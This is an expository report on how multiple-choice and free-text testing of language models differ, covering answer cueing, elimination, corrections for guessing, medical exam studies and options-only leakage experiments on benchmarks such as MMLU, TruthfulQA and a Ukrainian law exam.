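# Multiple-choice and free-text testing of language models: answer cues, elimination, and the grading of biomedical answers

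## What a multiple-choice score measures

A multiple-choice test gives a language model a question and a short list of possible answers. The model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the right answer. Researchers call a fixed collection of such questions a benchmark, and they use benchmarks to compare models and to judge how much a model knows about a subject such as medicine or law. As in exams for people, a test-taker who picks the right answer from a list may not be able to give it without the list. Free-text testing avoids this weakness by showing the model only the question and having it write an answer. A person or, more often, another program then has to decide whether the answer is right.

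### One question, with and without its options

Here is an invented medical question in free-text form:

> A 61-year-old woman who has taken lithium for twenty years passes seven litres of very dilute urine a day. Which hormone have her kidneys stopped responding to?

The multiple-choice version adds four lines:

> A. Aldosterone
>
> B. Insulin
>
> C. Vasopressin
>
> D. Parathyroid hormone

The two sentences of the question are the stem. Option C is the key, or correct option, and the other three are distractors. Vasopressin makes the kidneys retain water, and long-term use of lithium can weaken this effect.

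A test-taker that sees only the stem has to come up with the name. It could write "vasopressin", "antidiuretic hormone" or "ADH", and a grader has to know that these all name the same substance. With the options in place, a program only has to compare one letter with another. The drawback is cueing, in which seeing the options leads a test-taker to an answer it would not have produced unaided.

### Why benchmarks adopted the format

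Frederick Kelly devised multiple choice in 1914 for a reading test in Kansas (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, 2025). The US Army adopted it for intelligence testing in 1917, and scoring machines later made it cheap enough for widespread use in schools and universities. Kelly came to doubt the format, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports his warning that such tests reduce learning to a search for shortcuts.

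People who build benchmarks for language models chose multiple choice for the same reason schools did. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, wrote that generated language is "notoriously difficult to evaluate and lacks a standard metric", so they built a test that a program could mark. Balepur and colleagues reported that 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard were multiple-choice. By their estimate, only about 7% of the queries in a collection of real ChatGPT queries asked the model to evaluate or compare existing answers.

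Six benchmarks recur in the research on answer cues:

- MedQA draws on medical board exams. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 questions in English, many of them long descriptions of a patient, and deleted one distractor at random from each to leave four options.
- MedMCQA has 193,155 four-option questions in 21 subjects. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, took them from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests. The stems are short, about 13 words on average. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, still includes it.
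- PubMedQA poses research questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation. The model reads the abstract of the relevant article without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, had experts label 1,000 items. They decided against asking models to write the conclusion, because writing styles vary too much.
- MMLU, the benchmark of Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine.
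- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with 12,032 questions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, removed easy items and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra distractors, which brought most questions to ten options and the average to 9.47.
- GPQA has 448 four-option questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to withstand a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human results: 34% for skilled non-experts with web access and 65% for experts. Its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, keeps 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong.

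### Generating an answer and telling answers apart

Chandak and colleagues state the difference between the two formats formally. Let Q be a question, R a model's response, and A_Q the set of all correct answers to Q. Grading a free-text answer means deciding whether R belongs to A_Q. This is easy when only one string is acceptable, or when algebra software can test whether two expressions are equal. For the lithium question, A_Q contains every name of the hormone and every sentence that makes the same claim, and nobody can write out the whole set.

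In multiple choice, the model receives Q together with one member *a* of A_Q and several wrong answers *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. It gets the mark only if it picks *a*. This solves the grading problem because only one response is acceptable. It also changes the task from finding a correct answer among all possible texts to distinguishing *a* from three (or nine) particular wrong answers, which machine-learning researchers call a discriminative problem. The model can do this using any feature that *a* has and the wrong answers lack, even if that feature isn't correctness.

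Some real work, such as ranking search results or judging other models' answers, also requires a model to compare texts in front of it, and multiple choice suits that ability well. But the format can stand in for writing answers only if recognising a correct answer is about as hard as producing one. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how plausibly models can write from the standpoint of a past period, tested this directly by offering models their own low-scoring free-text answers as distractors. All the reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer, could reject their own wrong answers. The paper notes that this seems to conflict with work from around 2024, which found models better at generating than at understanding. It suggests, as one possible explanation, that reasoning models have changed the balance.

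### Six routes to the right letter

A model that answers C to the lithium question may have got there in any of these ways:

1. It produces the answer and matches it. From the stem alone it arrives at "antidiuretic hormone", then looks for the option that means the same.
2. It recognises the answer. The name would not have come up unprompted, but "vasopressin" next to lithium and dilute urine looks right.
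3. It eliminates. Insulin controls blood sugar and parathyroid hormone controls calcium, so both go, and then aldosterone seems the weaker of the two that remain. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, argue that models may choose in this way, without holding any option to be distinctly correct.
4. It works backward from the options. For each hormone in turn it considers what would happen if the kidneys ignored it, and only vasopressin leads to litres of dilute urine. With a mathematics question, this means substituting each option into the equation, a tactic that Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, call "plug-and-chug".
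5. It follows a surface pattern, a feature of the options' wording that predicts the key without the stem. If the question-writer had put "vasopressin (antidiuretic hormone)" beside three bare names, length alone would have given the key away.
6. It guesses, and is right one time in four.

Only a model that took the first route could have written the answer without seeing the options. Of the other routes, elimination and working backward can still require a good deal of medical knowledge. Doctors also diagnose by exclusion, although they have to draw up the list of candidates first. For calculation questions, *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) lists elimination, working back from the answers and inference from the distractors as ways to reach the right option without doing the calculation. Raman and colleagues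 measure the part of a model's accuracy that depends on the options, which they call exploitation.

### How evaluators read a choice off a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Evaluators have three ways of turning these probabilities into a choice of answer, and the method affects how the model can reach that answer.

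The oldest method for scoring MMLU uses letter probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the model a prompt that contained the stem and the lettered options and ended with "Answer:". They then compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and took the most probable letter as the model's choice. The model could not write out any working before it answered.

Under the second method, the model writes text, usually including its working, and a program searches that text for a phrase such as "answer is (C)". Wang and colleagues scored MMLU-Pro this way. When both of their search patterns failed, the program picked an option at random, so even an unreadable response to a ten-option question earned a tenth of a mark on average. Reasoning models need this method because they always write out their working first. The method also lets a model test and reject the options one by one.

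The third method, often called cloze scoring, never shows the model the list of options. The evaluator appends each option to the stem separately and computes the probability that the model assigns to it as a completion. Long options are less probable simply because they contain more tokens, so evaluators usually divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) describes a further correction for options that are common phrases in any context, which compares each option's probability with and without the question. With cloze scoring, the model cannot eliminate options by comparing them, but stems that begin "Which of the following" make no sense without the list.

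The choice of method can matter more than the choice of model. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on the same questions by letter probability and by cloze scoring. The average on MMLU was 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by cloze. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, the order reversed, with 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by cloze. Part of each difference reflects how well the question fits the method, so the 23.5-point gap on MMLU is not the size of the cueing effect. Letter scoring can also understate knowledge, because a model may favour the right answer but fail to connect it with its letter, an error that Balepur and colleagues discuss as symbol binding.

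### What the correction for guessing removes

Guessing is the one route with a standard remedy. Suppose a model knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest. Its expected score is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. Solving for *p* gives the classical correction for guessing:

*p* = (score − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A score at chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Negative marking that deducts 1/(*k* − 1) of a mark for every wrong answer gives the same total. Benchmark designers have borrowed the idea from education. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, applies the formula to each question separately because the number of options varies. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) uses a related formula for questions about charts.

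The derivation assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, but a model may also have partial knowledge. Suppose a model takes a test with four options per question. It knows 40% of the answers and could write them unaided. On another 30% of the questions, it cannot name the answer but can rule out two distractors, and it picks at random between the remaining two options. On the last 30%, it guesses blindly.

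| What the model knows | Share of questions | Chance of picking the key | Points in the raw score | Points after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 40% | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| That two options are wrong | 30% | 1/2 | 15 | 10 |
| Nothing useful | 30% | 1/4 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 62.5 | 50 |

The raw score is 62.5%, and the correction lowers it to (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 50%. In free text the model would score 40%. The format gap, which is multiple-choice accuracy minus free-text accuracy on the same questions, is therefore 22.5 points. The correction removes 12.5 of them, and the other 10 come from elimination. Ruling out two distractors raised the model's chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in two, and the formula treats the extra correct guesses as known answers. A second model that knew half the answers and guessed blindly on the rest would also score 62.5%,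 so the score can't distinguish the two models. A model that could rule out two distractors on every question but write none of the answers would have a corrected score of 33%.

Longer lists of options do not necessarily help, because extra distractors make a blind guess less likely to succeed but don't prevent elimination unless they are hard to rule out. If the same model faced ten options and could still narrow the choices to two in the middle group, its raw score would fall to 58%, but its corrected score would rise to 53%.

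The correction also assumes that a blind guesser can do no better than picking at random. On PubMedQA, the answer is "yes" for 55.2% of the expert-labelled questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would get that score without reading anything. The formula with *k* = 3 would still count about a third of the answers as known.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared several scoring rules from education on 31 models. Negative marking, which penalizes guessing, ranked the models much as plain accuracy did. Under elimination scoring, a model rules out options and earns the proportion of distractors it has eliminated, or nothing if it eliminates the correct answer. This rule changed the ranking more than rewording the prompt did, which suggests that models differ in a skill at elimination that neither plain accuracy nor negative marking captures. Elimination scoring can show how far a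 model narrows the list, but testing which answers it could have written requires removing the options.

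## Evidence from examinations taken by people

Medical educators began comparing multiple-choice and free-text questions decades before anyone tested a language model, because a doctor seeing a patient has no list of options. The US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) adopted multiple choice in the 1950s, and some state medical boards objected and stopped recognising its exams for licensing. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) recount this history in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* and report the best-controlled experiment so far.

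### Cueing in both directions

Seeing a question's options can change whether a person answers it correctly. Positive cueing means that the person is right with the options and wrong without them. Negative cueing means that the options lead the person away from a correct answer they could have given unaided. In the lithium question, a student who can't name the hormone but picks vasopressin from the list shows positive cueing. A student who would have written "antidiuretic hormone", but doesn't know it is also called vasopressin and so picks aldosterone, shows negative cueing. The format gap is the share of positive cases minus the share of negative ones, so it can be small even when many answers change.

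In 1996, Schuwirth and colleagues compared multiple-choice and short-answer questions with matched content. According to Mee and colleagues' summary, the multiple-choice questions were easier by a modest but stable margin. The two tests were almost equally reliable, with coefficients of 0.87 for multiple choice and 0.88 for short answers. This coefficient, usually between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the questions in a test separate strong candidates from weak ones. Both findings have recurred in most later work.

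### The very-short-answer trials

Very-short-answer questions, which students answer in a few words, are easy to mark. A group at Imperial College London tested them in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions* (Sam, Hameed and colleagues, 2016). The group gave 266 medical students 15 clinical questions in this form, then the same 15 with answer options. Students could not go back to change an answer. On every question, more students answered correctly when they had the options.

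One question described a patient with suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which acids called ketones build up in the blood. Only 42 students wrote that they would test for ketones. Another 165 chose that test when they saw it on the list. The authors consider the test an important immediate step that a junior doctor should recall unprompted, so failing to recall it is more worrying than forgetting a name.

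Sam then led a much larger study in 2018, *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions* (2019). In it, 1,417 final-year volunteers from 20 UK medical schools answered 50 questions without options, then immediately answered the same 50 with five options each. Scores were 21 percentage points higher with options. On questions they had got wrong without options, students chose the correct option 42.7% of the time on average, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing. If they either recognised the correct option or guessed blindly on each of these questions, correcting for guessing gives a recognition rate of about 28%.

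A weakness of this design is that everyone saw the options second. Students had already thought about each question once, and a second attempt tends to raise scores in any format. An earlier trial by the same group, *Very-short-answer questions* (2018), had randomised the order for 299 students. The gap shrank substantially when the options came first, presumably because students remembered the correct option and wrote it down later. Van Wijk and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, found the same in the Netherlands. Positive cueing occurred on about 20% of questions when the short answers came first, and on 4% to 8% when the options did. These are shares of all questions, so they are not comparable with the 42.7%, which counts only questions students missed without seeing the options. Neither order gives a clean estimate, because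 putting the short answers first probably overstates cueing and putting the options first hides it.

Mee and colleagues compared multiple-choice and short-answer questions without showing anyone the same question twice. They took 100 questions that the NBME had already used in the US medical licensing exam and made a short-answer version of each by removing the options and adjusting the final line. Over 12 months, they placed both versions in an internal medicine exam that counted towards students' grades. Each candidate received two study questions in each format, assigned at random, and about 176 people answered each short-answer version. On the 71 questions that could be scored fairly in both formats, candidates got 80% right with options and 65% without.

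That 15-point gap is the most trustworthy figure for people, and blind guessing explains little of it. Candidates who guess at random should pick every option about equally often. On the average question, only 1% of candidates chose the least popular distractor, so lucky guesses can account for roughly one point of the 15. Most of the rest must come from people who knew something relevant but not enough to write the answer.

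Thirteen of the 71 questions were easier without options, an effect called negative cueing. Earlier researchers thought this happens when one distractor is especially attractive. Mee and colleagues found, however, that the most popular distractor did not draw a significantly larger share of candidates on these questions than on the others. Negative cueing therefore has no established explanation, at least at the level of whole questions.

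The wider literature on very short answers contains less evidence than its confident conclusions suggest. In *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) could pool scores from only three studies. The combined difference in scores between the two formats was not statistically significant until they excluded one study, in which students had done much better without answer options.

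### Test-wiseness and the rules for writing items

Some candidates can find the correct option without medical knowledge by exploiting the question writer's mistakes. Educators call this test-wiseness, which *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* defines as recognising the answer without using knowledge or skill in the subject.

*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* gives two examples from medical teaching. The first question asks for the easiest way to get an update on medical information, and its stem ends with "is". Four of the options are plural ("books", "newspapers" and so on) and the fifth is "the internet", so a student can identify the correct answer from grammar alone. Such errors usually affect the distractors, because writers take more care over the correct answer. The second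 question describes a drowsy, dehydrated 20-year-old and asks what a blood test will show. Three options are low, high and normal glucose. One of these must be true of any patient, so a test-wise student can ignore the other two, which concern calcium and metabolic alkalosis.

Guides for question-writers contain rules against each kind of mistake. All the options should belong to the same category, follow grammatically from the stem and be about equally long, and the distractors should be plausible to someone who doesn't know the answer. According to the *'Bare bones' multiple choice question item writing guide*, a question should also pass the cover test, meaning that a knowledgeable candidate can answer it with the options covered up. A stem such as "Which of the following statements is true?" automatically fails this test. Under the same guide, a candidate with good exam technique should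 not be able to answer a question about a medical image without looking at the image.

Even professional questions often fail the cover test. Three physicians read a sample of the short answers in the NBME experiment and rejected 29 of the 100 questions as too ambiguous to score. A typical problem was a stem that asked for the best next step in diagnosis. When five laboratory tests are listed below it, the candidate knows what sort of answer to give, but without them a sensible doctor might propose many different things. One question that passed the screening had "No further testing is indicated" as its correct answer. It became very hard without its options, because few people answer a question about the next step by saying that there isn't one. In cases like these the options help define the question, so removing them changes what is being asked as well as removing a hint.

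The NBME's editors work to remove test-wise cues, but the gap on their questions was still 15 points. So careless writing is unlikely to be the main reason people do better with options, though it could add a good deal to the gap on less carefully edited tests.

### The case for multiple choice

Defenders of multiple-choice exams mostly accept that providing options raises scores. They argue that exams are meant to rank candidates or decide who passes, and that a bonus shared by everyone changes neither outcome if the pass mark allows for it. Palmer and Devitt (2007) make this argument in *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education*, where they cite a reported 11-point advantage for multiple choice and suggest that examiners could adjust the grading to account for it.

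If the bonus is fairly uniform, as the argument requires, scores in the two formats should correlate highly. Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, combined 102 studies from many subjects. Scores were 0.65 standard deviations higher in closed formats such as multiple choice, and the average correlation between closed and open formats was 0.67. An earlier review of 67 studies by Rodriguez also found a correlation of 0.67.

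A correlation of 0.67 would allow many candidates to change places, but some of that movement would come from measurement error, which lowers the correlation between two tests even when they measure exactly the same thing. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The 20-school UK study had reliabilities of 0.69 with options and 0.73 without, and for tests that reliable, an observed 0.67 would imply a true correlation of about 0.94. The smaller randomised trial had reliabilities of about 0.85 and 0.91, which would imply only about 0.76. The defence is nearly right in the first case and noticeably weaker in the second, and the pooled figure doesn't show which case is typical.

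Another approach is to compare how well each format predicts something outside the test. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) used two large international school surveys, one of reading and one of mathematics. Among German pupils, scores in either format correlated at about 0.5 with school grades, and the correlations differed by no more than 0.02 between formats. In the NBME experiment, each short-answer question correlated with the candidate's result on the rest of the exam about as well as its multiple-choice version did (0.19 against 0.18), even though the rest of the exam was entirely multiple-choice. Schuwirth and Van Der Vleuten (2004), in *Different written assessment methods*, conclude more generally that the competence a question tests depends more on what it asks than on how the candidate records the answer.

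Multiple choice also covers more material in the same time. Candidates in the NBME experiment took 83 seconds per question with options and 105 without, a larger difference than typing alone would explain. Mee and colleagues used these times to reconsider the reliabilities from the 20-school study. Short answers had been more reliable with equal numbers of questions (0.73 against 0.69), but in equal testing time multiple choice would have room for 28% more questions, raising its reliability to 0.74. Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, reported that complex open-ended tests, such as essays, take 4 to 40 times as long to administer as multiple-choice tests.

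Free-text answers are easier to mark than they used to be, at least when they are only a few words long. The Imperial group's software grouped identical answers so that an examiner judged each distinct answer only once. For a question whose answer was pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the 266 students in the pilot gave 19 different answers, of which examiners accepted seven. Marking the whole 20-school study took 24.5 hours of clinicians' time, or 1.25 seconds per student per question, at an estimated cost of £2,655. The American Board of Internal Medicine has proposed a format that avoids marking altogether. *The generated response option item* (Cook and Clauser, 2015) describes how the candidate types part of an answer and then chooses among all the stored answers that match it. In a geography test, for example, typing "guinea" brings up four countries. Candidates must therefore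 recall part of the answer before they see any options, although a half-remembered word may be enough.

A recent comparison by the American Board of Pathology supports the practical part of the defence more than the claim that the formats are interchangeable. In spring 2025, Procop, McCarthy and colleagues (2026, *A comparison of free-response and multiple-choice questions*) put one free-text question at the start of each of four certification papers and repeated it later in the same paper with answer options.

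| Subject of the question | Candidates | Options | Correct in free text | Correct with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal pregnancy tissue | 309 | 4 | 73.5% | 91.6% |
| Type of kidney tumour | 305 | 4 | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| Purpose of a statistical method in test validation | 276 | 5 | 3.3% | 28.6% |
| Target of an antibody in a rare blood disease | 269 | 5 | 64.7% | 90.0% |

These were simple recall questions, and the board marked them generously, ignoring spelling. Some of the gap reflects effort, because between a fifth and two-fifths of the candidates who failed each free-text question had left it blank. A correct answer earned extra credit, and a wrong one carried no penalty. Over 90% of the candidates who stated a preference preferred multiple choice. Their reasons included speed and less fatigue, as well as the two features critics mainly object to, which are that candidates can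 eliminate options and that seeing a list helps them remember.

### What carries over to language models

The findings about the questions themselves should carry over to language models. A plural option after a singular verb and a set of options that covers every possibility are visible to any reader. Models may be exposed to more of these flaws than medical students are, since many benchmarks lack the editing and trial runs that a licensing exam goes through. Ambiguity carries over too. If 29 of 100 professionally written questions had no fair free-text version for medical students, a model that fails such a question without its options was not necessarily relying on cues when it had them. Any format gap measured on unscreened questions will combine the effects of cues and ambiguity.

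The size of the 15-point gap in people does not transfer to models. It depends on what medical students partly know and on how well a list of options helps them remember under pressure, and a model's partial knowledge may be distributed quite differently. The argument from testing time is also much weaker for models, which don't tire. An evaluator can run thousands of questions in either format, so an extra 22 seconds per question matters much less than the cost and accuracy of grading.

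An evaluator can give a model the same question in both formats in separate sessions, with no memory carried between them. This makes models easier to study than students in one respect, since it removes the order effect that complicated the British and Dutch trials.

However, models may have been trained on the test questions. Exam boards keep live questions secret, but many benchmarks are public, and Balepur and colleagues list leakage into training data among the main faults of multiple-choice datasets. A model that has memorised a question and its answer could do well in both formats. Its scores would then show no format gap, and the free-text score would overstate its knowledge as much as the multiple-choice score did.

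The correlation of 0.67 also comes from groups of people, most of whom had learned a subject in broadly similar ways. Models differ more in how they were made, and a developer could train one heavily on multiple-choice questions, which might raise its multiple-choice score but not its free-text score. Examiners set pass marks for candidates who will see the options, so the marks already account for how much the options usually help people. Saying that a model has "passed" a medical exam therefore assumes that the options helped it about as much as they help a medical student.

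## Experiments that take away the question, the image or the knowledge

These experiments remove something a model should need to answer a question correctly, then measure how much of its score remains. If a researcher hides the question but shows the options, and the model still picks the correct one more often than chance, the options themselves must contain information about the answer. The same reasoning applies to a diagnostic question without its image, and to a question about an organ that doesn't exist.

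In an options-only test, a model would see only the four hormones from the lithium question and an instruction to choose the correct answer. The names alone reveal very little, so it should be right about one time in four. When one answer is correct more often than the others, as "yes" is in PubMedQA, the score to beat is higher. This score is called the majority baseline, and it comes from always giving the most common answer.

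### Options without questions

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave options-only prompts to four open models of 2023: LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2. The prompts came from MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), and each began with 5 to 25 solved examples in the same form. Accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it picked the right continuation 58.5% of the time without seeing the passage to be continued.

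One possible explanation is that the models were trained on these benchmarks and memorised the answers. Three prompts tested this by keeping the question but removing the information from the options. One repeated the correct answer as all four options, another left the four options blank, and the third omitted them. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy exceeded the baseline only once, by a small margin.

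Another possible explanation is that models tend to pick certain wordings. To test this, models were shown each option on its own and asked whether it was correct. A model that accepted *n* options, including the key, scored 1/*n*. It scored 0 if it accepted only distractors and 1/4 if it accepted nothing. On MMLU and ARC, models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so part of their success came from comparing the options. A model might, for example, pick the only even number alongside three odd ones. On HellaSwag the results were mixed, and Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time.

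Another experiment tested whether a model could work out the missing question by having it write one to fit the options and then answer it. This did about as well as the plain options-only prompt, and in 11 of 12 cases better than substituting a random question from the benchmark. In a sample of 50 ARC items on which LLaMA-2 chose the correct answer this way, 43 of its questions were answerable from the options, and 42% of those had the same meaning as the original. Reconstructing a question from its options takes some knowledge of the subject, so it's hard to dismiss as a trick. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, 2026) reports the same strategy in the written working of newer reasoning models.

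Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) came to a different view of memorisation in *Does Question Really Matter?*, which reports options-only tests of 17 open models on six benchmarks. Qwen2-72B, a 2024 model, scored 48.8% on MMLU. Shuffling the options barely changed the models' scores, but replacing the distractors with ones from other questions lowered Qwen2-72B's score to 35.3%. The researchers inferred that models had memorised particular sets of options together with their keys. They then trained LLaMA-2-7B on questions from 15 MMLU subjects, and its options-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 subjects it had not trained on.

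This experiment shows that memorisation can let a model succeed from the options alone, but not that it did so in the models as released. Swapping the distractors would also lower accuracy if models were comparing the options with one another. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because none of the memorisation prompts in the 2024 study showed the original four options. A model that had memorised a set of options, rather than the letter that follows a question, would have failed on all of those prompts. However, memorised answers can't easily explain the gain on the 15 subjects left out of training. That gain suggests that some patterns in the options carry over from one set of questions to another.

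### Training a model on the options alone

Chandak and colleagues measured how strong those patterns are by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, to predict the key from the options alone. They tested it on questions it had not trained on. When a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on half of the test questions and tested it on the other half.

Four of the benchmarks they used have not appeared earlier in this report. SuperGPQA is a larger successor to GPQA, built with help from language models. TruthfulQA v2 has two-option questions about common misconceptions. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, filtered to remove faulty items. MMMU-Pro has questions about images, but the classifier received neither the image nor the question. The last column below is corrected for guessing, which makes benchmarks with different numbers of options easier to compare.

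| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |

The classifier scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and MMLU has four. The likely reason is that GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra distractors, while the correct answer came from the original question. A classifier can detect a difference in writing style without knowing the subject. If it spotted all six added distractors and then did as well on the remaining four options as it does on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to the 41% observed. Nobody has shown that it works this way, but the calculation gives an idea of how much a difference in style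 could raise the score.

HellaSwag also combines human-written keys with machine-written distractors, and it leaked most in the 2024 study. The problem can remain even when a single author writes everything. YourBench uses a language model to write the question, the key and the distractors from a source document. The classifier scored 61% on YourBench's replica of MMLU, so the model that wrote it apparently phrased its correct answers differently from its wrong ones.

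TruthfulQA was first intended for free-text answers, so it included many paraphrases of each reference answer for graders to match answers against. The paraphrases of wrong answers then became distractors in a multiple-choice version. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. Five of the options are some form of falling in, drowning, dying or falling in love, and the other says that nothing happens. A test taker can also rule out any option that implies another, since it can't be the only correct one. *Gaming TruthfulQA*, by the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025), showed that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, could reach 79.6% with the question hidden.

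TruthfulQA's creators replied in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) with the two-option version, matching the wrong answer to the right one in format and length where they could. With only two options, there is no odd one out. The classifier scored 83% on this version, so it must have used some other cue.

A trained classifier measures how much can be learned from a benchmark's answer options, which may be far more than a model uses without that training. Prompted with the options from MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B scored 23% before training and 41% after it. The 41% is a minimum estimate of what the options reveal, because a better classifier might separate keys from distractors more successfully. The 23% is closer to what the model does by itself. The two methods also give opposite rankings for HellaSwag and GoldenSwag. GoldenSwag leaks less to a prompted model, but after training the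 classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

### Screening items against a model

An obvious fix is to delete the questions whose surface features give away the answer. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of such features in fifteen datasets, includes a procedure that removes question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA one at a time until a classifier can barely tell true answers from false ones. The 476 pairs that remain, out of 790, contain few cues that this classifier can use, but a more capable model may detect others.

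Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested that worry directly. The study, from August 2026 with additions in November, uses 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine published for testing candidate judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options for each question, eight times in random orders, and chose correctly 38.3% of the time. The options gave away the answer mainly in a minority of questions. Haiku chose correctly on all eight attempts for 11.8% of questions, where chance would predict almost none, and on no attempt for 29.3%.

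Ovcharov then rejected every question that Haiku had answered correctly five times or more, which left 8,128 questions. Haiku's accuracy on these from the options alone was 20.4%, but GPT-5.6's was 51.5%.

Raw scores like these can mislead, because many models favour a particular letter. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the questions, and A was correct on 29% of them, so it beat chance without using the options' content. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculated the score that each model's preference for certain letters would earn alone, by multiplying how often it picked each letter by the share of questions on which that letter was correct, then adding the four products. The difference between the model's actual score and this figure measures what it gained from the wording.

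| Model | Options-only accuracy | Score from letter habit alone | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for screening) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Of the 18 models that took no part in the screening, only the first four in the table scored far above their letter habit. The other 14 were within about three points of it. Screening against a weak model therefore worked for most models, but not for the strongest.

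The strong models were probably not using a cue as simple as length, since always choosing the longest option scores 27.8% on the full set. They were also not just recognising quotations, since a program that searched for each option in 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation found the key only 12.8% of the time. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor says "various" instead of "minor". Only the correct wording is a phrase from the civil code, so anyone who knows the code could pick it out without seeing the question. A model that did this would be using legal knowledge, but not the knowledge the examiner meant to test.

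Memorisation is hard to rule out because the questions and answer keys had been public since 2024. Ovcharov hid one distractor from each question in a sample and asked models to supply its exact words, which nobody could deduce from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the hidden wording on 8.6% of the questions and GPT-5.4 on 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the material. But they chose the correct answer no more often on those questions than on the rest.

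Rewriting the distractors also failed. Ovcharov replaced them with true legal statements from the answer keys of other questions, and Sonnet 4.6's options-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score well below chance is no improvement, because a test-taker who knows that the most attractive option is usually wrong can avoid it.

Ovcharov found no leak in LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams whose options all refer to statements in the stem (for example, "i and iii"). Without the stem, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%. Cao and colleagues likewise found that every model scored close to chance in MMLU subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are often numbers or truth values. How much a question can leak depends heavily on how much information its options contain, so a list of four hormones gives a model fewer clues than four sentences about treatment.

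Screening out questions that models can answer from the options alone can also make a benchmark look more inflated than it was. Cao and colleagues deleted the questions that any of their 17 models could answer fairly reliably this way, and accuracy on the remaining HellaSwag questions fell by an average of 22.8 points. But such questions tend to be easier in other ways too. With the stem present, Sonnet 4.6 answered 90.5% of the questions Ovcharov rejected correctly, compared with 74.0% of those that passed. Removing easy questions lowers a score whether or not the model needed the options to answer them.

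### Questions about an invented gland

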